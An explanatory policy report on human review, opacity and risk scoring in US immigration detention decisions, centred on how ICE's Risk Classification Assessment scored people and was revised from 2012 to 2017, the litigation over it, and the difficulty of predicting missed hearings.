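# Human review requirements and bans on opaque or risk-scored AI in immigration and detention decisions

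## Which decisions are at issue, and where does AI enter them?

Immigration detention means holding a non-citizen under civil immigration law, not as punishment for a crime, usually to make sure that they attend hearings or can be found when the government wants to remove them from the country. In a custody decision, an official chooses whether to detain the person, release them outright, or release them on bond (money they lose if they fail to appear) or under supervision. Much of that decision is a prediction of what the person would do if released, and governments increasingly use software to make such predictions.

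In the United States, three agencies of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) run most of the immigration system. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) controls the border, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests, detains and removes people, and Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) handles applications such as asylum and citizenship. For 2025, CBP reported 83 uses of AI and ICE reported 51, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). *Automating Deportation* (Mao, Shah and colleagues, 2024) quotes the White House definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. That can include a program that adds up points as well as a chatbot.

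### One case, from visa to removal

Suppose a student enters the United States on a visa and stays after it expires. She is invented, but the software is real.

A consular officer grants the student's visa, and a CBP officer admits her at the airport, where software can check her identity by comparing faces. CBP also built face recognition into CBP One, a phone app that asylum seekers at the Mexican border had to use to get an appointment. *Immigrants vs. Artificial Intelligence* (Guirguis, 2026) cites a press report that the app often failed to register darker-skinned users. Someone whose face the app failed to register got no appointment, so there was no decision for an officer to review.

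If the student asks to extend her stay, a USCIS officer decides. In 2024 USCIS was developing a model to predict whether it should approve such requests, according to Mao and colleagues, campaigners who want DHS to stop using these tools.

Once her visa has lapsed, ICE may arrest her. Officers choose whom to look for, and they need an address. ICE has a tool for finding addresses, Palantir's ELITE. It extracts them from records such as rap sheets and warrants, which are slow to read by hand, according to the inventory entry for DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*. ELITE is not used to decide whether ICE detains anyone, though a wrong address could bring officers to the wrong door.

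The custody decision comes next. If ICE arrested her without an administrative warrant, an officer generally has to make this decision within 48 hours, and she has to show that she is neither a flight risk nor a security risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Law of Immigration Detention* (2022). (Flight risk, or the risk of absconding, is the chance that she fails to appear or goes into hiding.) For this decision, ICE has used the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) since 2012, a points-based program that recommends whether to detain or release. If the officer keeps her in custody, she can ask an immigration judge for a bond hearing. The judge, who works for the Department of Justice rather than DHS, can release her or set the bond. Either side can then appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals. Federal courts mostly cannot review the choice to detain, but they can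 hear a habeas corpus petition, a claim that the detention is unlawful.

Suppose she is released and ICE enrols her in its electronic monitoring program, which had nearly 200,000 people in 2024, according to Mao and colleagues. She now checks in through a phone app or wears a GPS tracker. About once a week, ICE and its contractor, BI Incorporated, appear to run an algorithm that produces her "Hurricane Score", an estimate of how likely she is to stop complying. ICE gets an automatic alert if the score changes. An ICE officer decides whether to tighten the monitoring, relax it or keep it the same.

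Meanwhile, an immigration judge hears her removal case, where she may claim asylum as a defence. If she had applied to USCIS before the arrest, an asylum officer would have looked at the claim first, and a program called Asylum Text Analytics might have compared her written account with other people's. If she loses, ICE normally holds her for the 90 days in which it is meant to remove her. If no country will take her, officials must decide again whether to keep her in custody.

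### What a custody decision can legally rest on

The U.S. Supreme Court examined the reasons for immigration detention in *Zadvydas v. Davis* (2001). The case concerned two men whom the government had ordered deported but no country had agreed to accept. The Court treated their detention as civil and assumed that it was not meant to punish. The government argued that detention helped make sure people appeared at immigration proceedings and protected the community.

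Neither reason was strong enough to support holding the men indefinitely. Preventing flight is a weak reason for detention when removal is unlikely anyway. The Court had allowed preventive detention on grounds of danger only for specially dangerous people and with strong procedural protections, but here the detainee had to prove that he was not dangerous. The Court therefore read the statute as permitting detention after a removal order only for as long as removal reasonably requires, and it presumed that six months is reasonable. After that, if the detainee gives good reason to think that removal is unlikely in the foreseeable future, the government has to produce evidence to the contrary. The Court also held that the alternative to detention was supervision under conditions the men could not violate, rather than letting them live at large.

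One of the two men, Kim Ho Ma, had a manslaughter conviction from a gang shooting at 17. Officials kept him locked up because, given his former gang membership, the nature of his crime and his plan to join a prison hunger strike, they could not conclude that he would stay nonviolent. No risk score appears in the Court's account of that decision, but officials were predicting violence from a short list of facts about him. A risk score is the same kind of prediction, made more uniformly.

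But some detentions involve no prediction. The four main detention provisions of US immigration law differ widely in how much room they leave for prediction. The table follows the Congressional Research Service and adds a 2025 amendment.

| Provision | Whom it covers | Release | Where a forecast of risk matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 U.S.C. 1226(a) | People arrested while the government decides whether to remove them | Bond of at least $1,500, or release on conditions | Throughout: flight risk and danger are the test |
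| 8 U.S.C. 1226(c) | People with certain criminal or terrorism-related grounds for removal and, since 2025, some people arrested for theft-related crimes | Almost never | Hardly at all: a judge can check only whether the person belongs in the category |
| 8 U.S.C. 1225(b) | "Applicants for admission", including people arriving at the border | Only "parole", for urgent humanitarian reasons or significant public benefit | Only if DHS considers parole |
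| 8 U.S.C. 1231(a) | People with a final removal order | Generally none for 90 days, then possible under supervision | After the 90 days |

A risk score can influence the decision most under section 1226(a), because the U.S. Code's *Apprehension and detention of aliens* says only that the government "may continue to detain" the person or may release them. Where detention is mandatory, a low score cannot lead to release.

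The categories of mandatory detention have been growing. Until January 2025, section 1226(c) reached people on criminal grounds only if their convictions or conduct made them inadmissible or deportable, according to the ILRC's *Understanding Mandatory Detention* (2025), a guide for immigration lawyers. Under the Laken Riley Act, an arrest or charge for a theft-related crime is now enough for certain non-citizens, even without a conviction, according to Congressional Digest's *What Congress Is Doing on Mandatory Detention* (2025). The government has also begun to apply section 1225(b) to people who crossed the border without inspection years ago. The Third Circuit rejected that reading in *Buele Morocho v. Warden Philadelphia FDC* (2026), and the Supreme Court has agreed to consider it, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court to hear dispute over Trump's mandatory detention policy* (2026).

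Article 9 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States ratified in 1992, forbids arbitrary detention. Detaining someone for immigration control is not arbitrary in itself, but the government must be able to justify it as reasonable, necessary and proportionate in the person's circumstances, and must reassess it over time. The UN Working Group on Arbitrary Detention took a stricter position in 2018. It called for detention only as a last resort and for the shortest period, and described automatic or mandatory detention as arbitrary, according to a report on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian news service. Its conditions also include an individual assessment of each person, according to a statement that year by QUNO, the Quakers' UN office.

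That duty gives reasons both for and against using software. A score is based on at least some facts about the person, which a mandatory category mostly is not. But it uses only the facts its designers chose, and everyone who shares those facts gets the same score.

### Four kinds of system

The tools in the student's case work in quite different ways, and they go wrong in different ways too.

- Fixed points scores add up numbers that people chose in advance, e.g. so many points for a missed hearing and fewer for a settled address. ICE's RCA is the main example. Anyone who has the scoring sheet and the facts can redo the sum by hand.

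- Models trained on past cases get their weights from data. Developers supply old cases with known outcomes, and the computer searches for the combination of facts that best reproduces those outcomes. USCIS has one called Predicted to Naturalize, a machine-learning tool that screens citizenship applications and predicts whether the applicant is eligible.

- Triage tools sort cases by priority or level of scrutiny without formally deciding them. Asylum Text Analytics scans the narrative part of asylum applications for language that recurs across them, which USCIS treats as a sign of copied stories.

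- Generative tools produce text, usually by summarising documents or extracting details from them. DHS lists ELITE, the address finder, under this heading. A points score can weigh a true fact badly, whereas a generative tool can get the fact itself wrong.

These kinds overlap. Asylum Text Analytics uses machine learning as well, and it is a triage tool because of the job it does.

A trained model's predictions depend heavily on which "known outcome" it learned from. That outcome may be what a person did, such as missing a check-in, or what an official decided. A model trained on officials' decisions will tend to reproduce those officials' habits. Mao and colleagues cite a study of citizenship decisions from 2014 to 2018 which found that USCIS was less likely to approve Black, Latino and Muslim applicants, other factors being equal. If USCIS trained its tool on decisions like those, the tool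 may well repeat the pattern. As of 2024 the agency had not explained how the tool reached its predictions, so outsiders could not check whether it did.

### How a score becomes a recommendation

A score becomes a recommendation only when someone chooses a cutoff. For example, a flight-risk score of 7 out of 10 means "detain" only if someone has decided that 7 is high enough.

Suppose a program gives 1,000 people risk scores from 1 to 10, and 120 of them score 8 or more while another 230 score 6 or 7 (the numbers are made up). With the cut-off at 8, the program recommends detaining 120 people. With the cut-off at 6, it recommends detaining 350, although the people, data and formula are the same. Choosing the cut-off means judging how many people who would have turned up it is acceptable to detain in order to hold one who would not. Statistics can inform that judgment but cannot settle it.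 An agency can increase or reduce the number of people recommended for detention by moving the cut-off alone.

Leaving out the cut-off does not avoid the problem, because an officer who sees a score of 7 still has to decide whether that is high, and another officer may decide differently.

Triage tools also have cut-offs, though these are easier to overlook. Two people who fled the same attack, or who used the same translator, may well describe it in similar sentences, so Asylum Text Analytics needs a threshold for how similar the text must be before it is flagged. Mao and colleagues complained that USCIS had not explained how the program distinguishes ordinary applications from suspicious ones.

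### Three demands that are easy to confuse

Critics of these systems ask for different things, sometimes in the same sentence:

1. Human review: a person examines every decision that AI has influenced, and can reach a different result.

2. A ban on opaque systems: the government may not use a tool if its reasons for an output are unavailable to the person affected or to a reviewer, whether because of secrecy or because of complexity.

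3. A ban on risk scores in detention: the government may not lock someone up on the strength of a score, however open the formula and however careful the reviewer.

In a 2024 letter to the immigrant rights group Just Futures Law, DHS's chief AI officer, Eric Hysen, wrote that the Hurricane Score "does not make decisions on detention, deportation, or surveillance" and that it informs human decision-making. According to the letter, ICE officers consider the score along with other information (Fortune, 2024). By that account, the score meets the demand for human review, at least formally.

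It does much worse on opacity. Hysen's letter listed several inputs, including the number of violations, the time spent in the program and whether the person has a travel document. The list is better than nothing, but the student cannot learn from it how much each input counted or how she could lower her score. An officer who has only the score is not much better placed to spot a mistake in it.

A ban on risk scores in detention would not cover the Hurricane Score if ICE officers use it only to choose between a phone app and an ankle monitor. Mao and colleagues worry that ICE could also use the score to justify detaining people again, and the ban would cover that use.

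ICE could satisfy the demand for human review and the ban on opaque systems by printing a points score on a single page, publishing every weight and the cut-off, and having a senior officer recheck each result. This would still break a ban on risk scores in detention, because the objection to those scores is that people should not be locked up on a forecast drawn from how others behaved. ELITE produces no score, so a ban on scores would not apply to it.

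Treating the three demands as one matters in practice because an agency can then offer human review as an answer to all of them. According to the law and policy site Just Security, DHS has cited human review of the output as its reason for classifying some AI tools as having no impact on rights. The site objects that the output may still feed an investigation or a prosecution, and that people tend to defer to machine output, a tendency known as automation bias. If this bias is strong among immigration officers, human review protects people much less than DHS assumes.

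## How did ICE's detention score work?

The Risk Classification Assessment works like a long, scored questionnaire. An ICE officer enters facts about the person under arrest, partly from databases and partly from an interview, and the program turns them into a recommendation. ICE first used it in Baltimore and Washington in July 2012 and had extended it to the whole country by the end of January 2013. It then guided decisions about roughly 350,000 to 450,000 people a year. Noferi and Koulish's *The Immigration Detention Risk Assessment* (2015) explains that ICE adapted the idea from criminal justice reforms that had reduced the number of people in jail before trial. Advocates hoped it would also reduce the number of immigrants in detention.

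The scoring rules were secret at first. When a group of academics asked for them in 2014, DHS replied that it had no such records. The group sued, and the government signed a settlement the day before Donald Trump took office in January 2017. DHS eventually released more than 1,700 pages of rules, memos and training material. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) uses these documents to reconstruct the formula and its changes up to 2016.

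### From arrest to recommendation

In the first version, which ICE used until January 2014, the process had six steps.

1. The officer asked about special vulnerabilities, such as serious illness, disability, pregnancy, being the main carer for a child, or having survived torture or trafficking.

2. The program checked whether the law made detention mandatory. It looked at the grounds for removal that officers had entered, rather than at the person's convictions.

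3. The program added up public safety points, mostly from criminal records.

4. It added up flight risk points, mostly from the interview. This total could be negative, because ties to the community counted in the person's favour.

5. It sorted each total into low, medium or high, and a grid turned the two levels into a recommendation.

6. The officer recorded whether they agreed, and a supervisor made the decision.

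The program did not recommend detaining a vulnerable person unless detention was mandatory or the person had returned after a deportation. If both risk levels were low, it recommended release, and otherwise it left the choice to the supervisor. ICE still detained 63% of the vulnerable people it could legally have released, according to its early figures.

ICE's mandatory detention check wrongly counted violating a protection order (a court order to stay away from someone, for example) as a trigger for mandatory detention. Such a violation makes a person deportable, but Congress did not put it on the mandatory detention list. Evans and Koulish think the error may have denied thousands of people a chance at bond.

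### The points

The table gives the main public safety points in the first version.

| Public safety item | Points |
|---|---|
| The charge or conviction that brought the person to ICE | 2, 4, 6 or 7, by severity |
| The same, if it is domestic violence or driving under the influence | 7 |
| Further charges of those two kinds | 7 for one, 11 for two or more |
| Most serious remaining conviction | 0 to 7, by severity and age |
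| Other convictions | 1 to 4, by number and type |
| Two or more remaining violent charges | 1 to 5, by age |
| Open warrant for a violent crime | 5 |
| Breaking the conditions of supervision | 4, soon cut to 3 |
| Gang affiliation | 7 |

A total score of 0 to 4 was low, 5 to 11 medium, and 12 or more high. Charges counted even if prosecutors had dropped them, but not if a court had dismissed them. The released documents do not explain how officers were meant to tell the difference.

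The flight risk total combined warning signs, which added points, with ties, which subtracted them.

| Flight risk item | Points |
|---|---|
| Final removal order with no appeal pending | +5 |
| Earlier voluntary returns or departures | +2 for one or two, +5 for three or more |
| No stable address | +2 |
| No family or community support | +2 |
| Current drug use | +2 |
| Earlier flight after a removal order, or a breached bond | +1 each |
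| US-citizen spouse or child | −2 |
| Application pending with USCIS | −2 |
| Military service, own or spouse's | −2 |
| Lives with immediate family | −1 |
| Same address for six months or more | −1 |
| Work permit, lawyer, property, school enrolment, valid government ID | −1 each |

On this scale, a score of −5 or lower was low, −4 to +1 was medium, and +2 or higher was high. The low level was hard to reach because a person needed several ties at once.

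The grid then gave most people their recommendation:

| | Public safety low | Public safety medium | Public safety high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight risk low | Release | Supervisor to determine | Detain, eligible for bond |
| Flight risk medium | Supervisor to determine | Supervisor to determine | Detain, eligible for bond |
| Flight risk high | Detain, eligible for bond | Detain, eligible for bond | Detain, eligible for bond |

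Only one of the nine cells says "release". "Supervisor to determine" means that the program made no recommendation at all.

For example, a woman with no criminal record might have lived with her family at the same address for years and have a US-citizen child, a work permit and a lawyer. Her public safety score would be 0. Her flight risk score would be −6: −1 for living with family, −1 for the address, −2 for the child, −1 for the permit and −1 for the lawyer. Both risk levels would be low, so the program would recommend release.

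Without the permit and the lawyer, her flight score is −4, which is medium, so her case goes to the supervisor with no recommendation. This assumes that nothing else counts in her favour. A valid government ID would bring her back to −5 and "release". Finding a lawyer before her arrest could therefore change the outcome, although having one might be better evidence of her savings than of whether she plans to flee.

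If she had the permit and the lawyer, but police had arrested her for domestic violence and passed her to ICE, the charge alone would be worth 7 points, even without a conviction. Her public safety level would be medium, her flight risk would remain low, and the supervisor would have to decide.

For people in the "eligible for bond" cells, the program also suggested a bond amount by adding the two scores and multiplying by $1,000. A man with the same domestic violence charge, no stable address and no family or community support would score 7 and +4, so his suggested bond would be $11,000. Without the charge, it would be $4,000. ICE told its offices that the formula did not replace local practice on bond.

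### What the supervisor saw

The supervisor's screen showed the person's name, age and nationality, any vulnerability, the two risk levels and the recommendation. Supervisors could open the answers used to set the levels, but ICE did not require them to. A supervisor who overrode the recommendation had to write down a reason. If the program made no recommendation, the supervisor could detain the person without giving a reason.

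The score omitted several relevant facts. ICE's training material listed some of them, including threats to national security, eligibility for relief from removal, years of lawful residence and arrival as a child. Supervisors were supposed to weigh these themselves. Neither the detained person nor the immigration judge at a bond hearing got a copy of the result.

### Where did the weights come from?

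Nobody outside ICE seems to know how it chose the score's factors and weights. Evans and Koulish asked DHS for the data behind those choices but received none. In a guide, ICE attributed the method to "current industry standard risk assessment techniques" but gave no details. The released records contain no sign that ICE ever adjusted the scores based on who later absconded or committed a crime.

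The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, sent ICE questions about the tool, and the DHS Inspector General described its purpose in a February 2015 report on alternatives to detention. The questions and ICE's replies, as Evans and Koulish present them, did not test whether the scores predicted anything.

Evans and Koulish also question the weight given to a charge of driving under the influence, which scored 7, the same as intentional homicide. The program also chose a security level for people whom ICE detained, and for that purpose the same charge counted only as a low-severity offence. They argue that the designers knew the 7 was inflated and used it because ICE wanted to detain such people anyway. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The two ratings could differ for an honest reason, since a drunk driver can be a serious danger on the road and hardly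 any danger in a dormitory, but it is harder to justify scoring drunk driving the same as homicide.

### The officers push back

In February 2013, soon after the national launch, the program recommended detention without bond for 47% of people, detention with bond for 33%, and release for 0.8%. It left the other 20% or so to supervisors. In their final decisions, supervisors detained more people without bond (76%) but also released more (10%). They detained the other 15% with bond.

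Supervisors overrode a quarter of all recommendations. The largest group of overrides involved expedited removal, a fast-track procedure without a hearing before a judge. The program suggested bond in these cases, but supervisors kept changing it to no bond, and ICE rewrote the rule to match during 2013. The second-largest group involved driving under the influence, where supervisors refused the suggested bond in about 30% of cases. Some field offices detained everyone in such cases automatically, while others set a standard bond of $25,000.

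The tool was meant to make decisions uniform, but it conflicted with local habits, and in January 2014 ICE chose to change the tool. Headquarters wrote in a memo that the new scoring would "strengthen alignment" with ICE's priorities and with the decisions officers were already making. ICE expected supervisors to override the tool less often as a result.

The new version lowered the public safety cut-offs, so that medium risk began at 4 points rather than 5 and high risk at 9 rather than 12. It also raised drug possession, except for marijuana, from 2 points to 4. Together, these changes moved someone with one such conviction in the past five years from low risk to medium. For people without a record, the changes mostly favored release. Living with family, a settled address and a citizen child now counted −3 points each, and people with low public safety risk and medium flight risk got "release".

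ICE's approach has some merit because officers meet the person and can see things the form leaves out. If they keep rejecting a recommendation, the score may well be wrong. But an override shows only that an officer disagreed. To find out whether the officers were right, ICE would have had to release some of the people whose recommendations they had overridden and count how many absconded or reoffended. Evans and Koulish found no evidence of that kind behind the changes.

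The officers' disagreements with the algorithm also may not have been neutral corrections. In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) analysed 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the algorithm, and compared how often officers disagreed in writing with two of them. Under the earlier version, officers dissented in 33% of cases rated a low security risk and 18% of those rated high. Under the later one, the figures were 20% and 2%. Because officers objected more often to low ratings than to high ones, an agency that adjusts its scoring to reduce dissent will tend to make the scoring harsher.

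Officers' dissent also changed with politics while the algorithm stayed the same. They had been dissenting from about 26% of low-risk ratings when the ICE officers' union endorsed Trump for president on 26 September 2016. The rate rose to 43.5% the next day and 53.1% the day after. The spike was brief and the daily samples were small, since the study averaged only about 115 low-risk cases a day. Still, dissent had been rising for months before the election, and the unchanged formula cannot explain that rise.

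### The 2015 version

In November 2014 President Obama announced new priorities for immigration enforcement, and in February 2015 ICE rebuilt the flight risk score around them. Entering the country without authorization after 1 January 2014 now added 14 points, and a score of 9 or more meant high risk. Visa abuse added 7 points, which usually meant medium risk. If ICE had put the student from the previous section in the visa abuse category, her case would typically have gone to a supervisor, who would have needed a senior official's approval to detain her on that ground alone.

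To make room, ICE dropped most of the old factors. The score no longer gave people credit for having a work permit, a lawyer or a pending application, and it no longer even counted a history of absconding against them. Someone who had once fled after a removal order got no flight risk points for it, while someone who had crossed the border in February 2014 got 14.

ICE also stopped recommending bond for anyone, so every "detain" recommendation now meant detention without bond. Suspected gang affiliation rose to 9 points, enough by itself to rate a person a high public safety risk. Minor traffic offences fell to zero points.

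The next table shows the same woman's flight risk scores under all three versions. The first three rows assume that she entered before 2014.

| Her situation | First version | January 2014 | February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record; family, address, child, permit, lawyer | −6: release | −11: release | −3: release |
| The same without permit and lawyer | −4: supervisor | −9: release | −3: release |
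| First case plus a domestic violence charge | −6: supervisor | −11: supervisor | −3: supervisor |
| First case, but she crossed without authorization in spring 2014 | n/a | −11: release | +11: supervisor |
| The same, plus a domestic violence charge | n/a | −11: supervisor | +11: detain, no bond |

The last row shows how much the 2015 change could matter. Her family, address and the charge against her are the same in both columns, and only the scoring of her entry date and ties has changed.

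ICE's internal guide to the new scoring listed the enforcement priorities next to the recommendation that each would usually produce. For people outside the priorities, that was usually "release". Matching detention to the priorities made administrative sense, because ICE had limited space and the president was entitled to tell it whom to pursue first. But being a priority for removal is different from being likely to flee. The best argument for using the entry date is that recent arrivals may have weaker ties and so be more likely to abscond, which ICE could have tested. Evans and Koulish cite court attendance data that suggest the opposite, and conclude that the score was no longer connected to the two purposes that justify civil detention, preventing flight and protecting the public.

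### June 2017: "release" disappears

On 5 June 2017, under the Trump administration, ICE removed "release" from the program's possible recommendations, leaving only detention or referral to a supervisor. ICE also changed the scoring so that referrals fell by two-thirds. After that, the program recommended detention for more than nine in ten people.

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions from just before and just after the software changed on 5 June, a method called regression discontinuity in time. Releases, including releases on bond, fell suddenly from about 10% of decisions to about 5%. The people ICE arrested in early June were presumably much like those it arrested in late May, so the new software most likely caused the drop.

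Before June 2017, officers overrode the program well over half the time when it recommended release, but almost never when it recommended detention. They still rarely overrode detention recommendations after that, even though the program was now recommending detention for many people who would previously have received a different recommendation. Officers disagreed with the program slightly more often than before, but supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they chose release. Hausman knew of no criminal bail system in which judges so rarely rejected a recommendation to detain.

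Officers may have followed the software because they trusted it too much (automation bias). Or they may have understood that headquarters wanted more detention and treated the new software as an order. Hausman suggests that the pattern might reflect their lack of independence, since ICE officers, unlike judges, answer to supervisors. Training officers to question the program might help with automation bias, but it would do little if they saw the software as an order.

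ICE changed the flight risk scores on the same day it removed "release" as a recommendation, so Hausman could not separate the effects of the two changes. His data also did not include nationality or race, so he could not say which national or racial groups were harmed most.

The shift probably began before the software changed. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* (2020), a working paper using ICE data from 2013 to 2019, found that officers began rejecting the program's recommendations in February 2017, just after the inauguration. If so, the June change made official what officers were already doing, much as the January 2014 change had. This fits with Hausman's result, because he measured the extra drop in June, beyond any change earlier in the year.

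### New York and *Velesaca v. Decker*

In July 2018, the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) asked ICE for records about the 2017 change. It sued in December after receiving almost no response. The data it obtained cover ICE's New York field office. Between 2013 and June 2017, the office released about 47% of people the government had rated low risk. From June 2017 to September 2019, it released 3%, according to NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*.

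In February 2020, NYCLU and The Bronx Defenders, a public defence organisation, brought a class action for Jose Velesaca and others whom the office was holding without bond. They argued that ICE had a "No-Release Policy", although the law required it to consider each person individually. ICE mainly argued that it had no such policy and that its officers used their discretion case by case. It conceded that such a policy would conflict with the immigration statute, at least without formal rule-making, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*.

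Judge Alvin Hellerstein found, largely from the jump in detention rates, that the policy probably existed. On 31 March 2020 he ordered the office to return to the individual assessments it had made before June 2017. Later that year, according to the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, the plaintiffs' lawyers returned to court and said that ICE was still using the altered tool. They said the tool never recommended release and now also rated long-standing residents as high risks.

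The parties settled in March 2022, but ICE still denied ever having a no-release policy, Documented reported in *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022). The office agreed to consider release in every covered case, take disabilities and other vulnerabilities into account, and document each assessment.

On paper, this gave the plaintiffs most of what they had asked for. It made hardly any difference to the number of people released. In 2025 Hellerstein ruled that ICE was violating the settlement, and Newsday reported the figures before him:

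| Period | Released | Bond set |
|---|---|---|
| January 2013 to June 2017 | about 16% | about 13% |
| June 2017 to September 2019 | under 2% | 0.1% |
| March 2022 to February 2025 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The drop in New York was much larger than the halving that Hausman found nationally. ICE used the same software everywhere, so local practice must account for much of the difference. Most of the last period fell under President Biden, so the pattern outlasted the administration that had removed "release". Officers still detained nearly everyone, even though they were by then under a court-approved duty to consider each person individually.

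The judge ordered ICE to work out a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers. He also extended the monitoring by one day for every day ICE fails to comply, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*.

### The score in 2025 and 2026

Far less is public about how ICE uses the tool today. The full scoring tables that Evans and Koulish published end in 2016, and the 2017 changes are known only in outline. The New York case shows what officers there decided up to early 2025, but not what the tool recommended. The plaintiffs allege that the office detains even people with a low flight risk, which would mean that a low rating does little to help the person who gets it.

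The score probably also matters in fewer cases now that mandatory detention covers more people. When someone faced a mandatory detention charge, the versions that Evans and Koulish documented used the public safety score only to choose a security level. If the Supreme Court rejects the government's broad reading of section 1225(b), ICE will have to decide many more cases on flight risk and danger.

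## How well can absconding and danger be predicted?

Developers of a model trained on past cases normally test it against what people went on to do, a step that ICE seems to have skipped with the RCA. Someone building a model to predict absconding would go through roughly these steps:

1. Collect old cases that have ended, e.g. those of everyone ICE released in a given year.

2. Choose the outcome to predict, known as the label. It has to be something that a database records, such as a missed hearing.

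3. Choose the inputs, using only facts that an officer would have had on the day of the decision.

4. Fit the model to most of the cases, so that its predictions match their labels as closely as possible.

5. Test the model on the remaining cases. A model can match the cases it was fitted to by picking up coincidences, which will not recur in new cases.

6. Choose a cut-off and count the errors.

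A false positive is a person the tool flags who would have appeared, and a false negative is a person it does not flag who absconds. The number of each depends on the tool's quality and on the base rate, which is the share of the whole group that would abscond.

### A worked example with 1,000 people

As a made-up example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 people would abscond if ICE released them, and that a tool correctly classifies 70% of those who would abscond and 70% of those who would not. It flags 70 of the 100 absconders and 30% of the other 900, or 270 people. About four in five of the 340 people it flags would have appeared.

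People who would appear outnumber absconders nine to one, so even a modest error rate among them means many people are wrongly flagged. The tool's overall accuracy is 70%, lower than the 90% a tool would achieve by flagging nobody.

The flag is still useful. About 21% of the flagged people would abscond, compared with under 5% of the rest, so an agency could use it to decide whom to phone the day before a hearing.

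Raising the cut-off wrongly flags fewer people but misses more absconders. In the table, the high cut-off catches 40% of absconders and wrongly flags 10% of the others, while the low one catches 90% and wrongly flags 60%.

| Cut-off | Flagged | Would abscond | Would have appeared | Absconders missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 130 | 40 | 90 | 60 |
| Middle | 340 | 70 | 270 | 30 |
| Low | 630 | 90 | 540 | 10 |

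Lowering the cut-off from high to middle flags 30 more absconders and 180 more people who would have appeared, or six for each additional absconder. Lowering it from middle to low flags more than 13 people who would have appeared for each additional absconder. Even at the high cut-off, most of the people flagged would have appeared.

Researchers often summarize a tool's performance across all cut-offs with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the tool scores a randomly chosen absconder above a randomly chosen person who appears. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, a perfect tool gives 1, and the tool in the table gives about 0.75. The AUC does not depend on the base rate, so a tool can have a decent AUC even if most of its flags are wrong.

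Danger is harder to predict usefully because serious violence is rarer than missing court. If 2% of the 1,000 people would commit a violent crime, a tool with the same 70% rates would flag 308 people, of whom only 14 would commit one.

### How many people miss their hearings?

The base rate of missed immigration hearings is disputed. If someone misses a hearing, an immigration judge can order them removed in their absence ("in absentia"). The Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR), which runs the immigration courts, calculates the rate by dividing these orders by the cases in which judges reached a first decision. By this method, the rate for people outside detention was 34% in fiscal years 2016 to 2023, according to GAO's *Immigration Courts* (2024). The annual rate ranged from 10% in 2021, when the courts held far fewer hearings because of the pandemic, to 45% in 2019.

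Eagly and Shafer (2021), in *Measuring In Absentia Removal in Immigration Court*, counted pending as well as completed cases and found that 83% of people outside detention attended all their hearings between 2008 and 2018. The other 17% did not, compared with 34% under EOIR's method for the same years.

Both figures can come from the same data. Suppose 100 people have cases in court. Seventeen miss a hearing and get a removal order, 33 attend every hearing until the judge decides, and 50 are still waiting for a decision and have attended every hearing so far. EOIR would divide 17 by the 50 completed cases and get 34%. Eagly and Shafer would divide 17 by all 100 cases and get 17%.

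The Congressional Research Service's *At What Rate Do Noncitizens Appear for Their Removal Hearings?* (2021) sets out the objections to each method. Some of the 50 people who are waiting may miss a later hearing, so 17% could be too low. Eagly and Shafer also counted cases that judges had put on hold, in which nobody was expected in court. EOIR's method, by contrast, leaves out everyone who has attended every hearing but has no decision yet. This omission matters a lot when the backlog is growing, because a missed hearing can end a case at once, while a case can take years if the person keeps attending. The share who eventually miss a hearing is therefore probably between the two figures. Judges later reopened cases and cancelled 15% of the in absentia orders from 2008 to 2018.

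Whether most of the 70% tool's flags are right depends on which method gives the correct base rate. With a base rate of 17%, the tool flags 368 of 1,000 people, and 32% of those flagged would miss a hearing. With a base rate of 34%, it flags 436, and 55% of those flagged would miss one.

Neither method measures attendance directly, because EOIR does not record who attends hearings. Judges can log an absence, but they use the same code whether the person or their lawyer was missing. In six of GAO's ten interviews about the code, judges said they mostly used it when the lawyer was missing. Counts of in absentia orders also leave out people who missed a hearing but got no order, and they do not distinguish someone who never came from someone who came for years and missed once. EOIR agreed with GAO's recommendation to start recording attendance.

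GAO found an in absentia rate of 9% for people who had a lawyer at some point and 75% for people who never did. Some of this gap probably reflects selection, since people with strong asylum claims have more reason to attend and find it easier to get a lawyer. GAO still found a similar association after accounting for court location, nationality, language and placement on a special family docket. But in 2015 the RCA stopped giving any credit for having a lawyer.

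### The surge in missed hearings since 2025

More recent figures are much higher, though no source gives a rate directly comparable with GAO's. *Immigration Judges Issued Nearly 500K Removal Orders in FY 2025*, from the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration, reports more than 306,500 in absentia orders in fiscal year 2025, up from about 223,000 the year before. The Center (2026) counts just under 767,400 decisions that year, so about 40% were in absentia orders. Those decisions include the cases of people in detention, who rarely miss hearings because DHS is responsible for bringing them, so the rate for everyone else was presumably higher.

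In absentia removal orders against asylum applicants rose from 19,068 to 50,151 in a year, with another 21,086 in the last three months of 2025, according to EOIR's *Asylum Applicant In Absentia Removal Orders* (2026). The Dallas Observer reported that in absentia orders in Dallas rose from 53% of completed cases in January 2025 to 79% in November.

Fear is the most likely cause of the rise in missed hearings. NPR found that no-shows rose in the ten busiest cities from the summer of 2025, around the time ICE began arresting people at immigration courts. In San Diego, the Center for Comparative Immigration Studies (2026) documented 401 courthouse arrests between May 2025 and January 2026, and described people who stayed away because they feared detention or deportation to a distant prison. Lawyers told NPR that lost or misaddressed notices also contributed.

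Scheduling also affects how many people miss their hearings. In May 2026 the courts began scheduling hearings in bulk. In absentia orders rose from 34,725 that month to a record of more than 53,800 in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump DOJ making tens of thousands more immigrants eligible for deportation*. In New York City they more than doubled, from 2,189 to 4,447, according to the Brooklyn Eagle.

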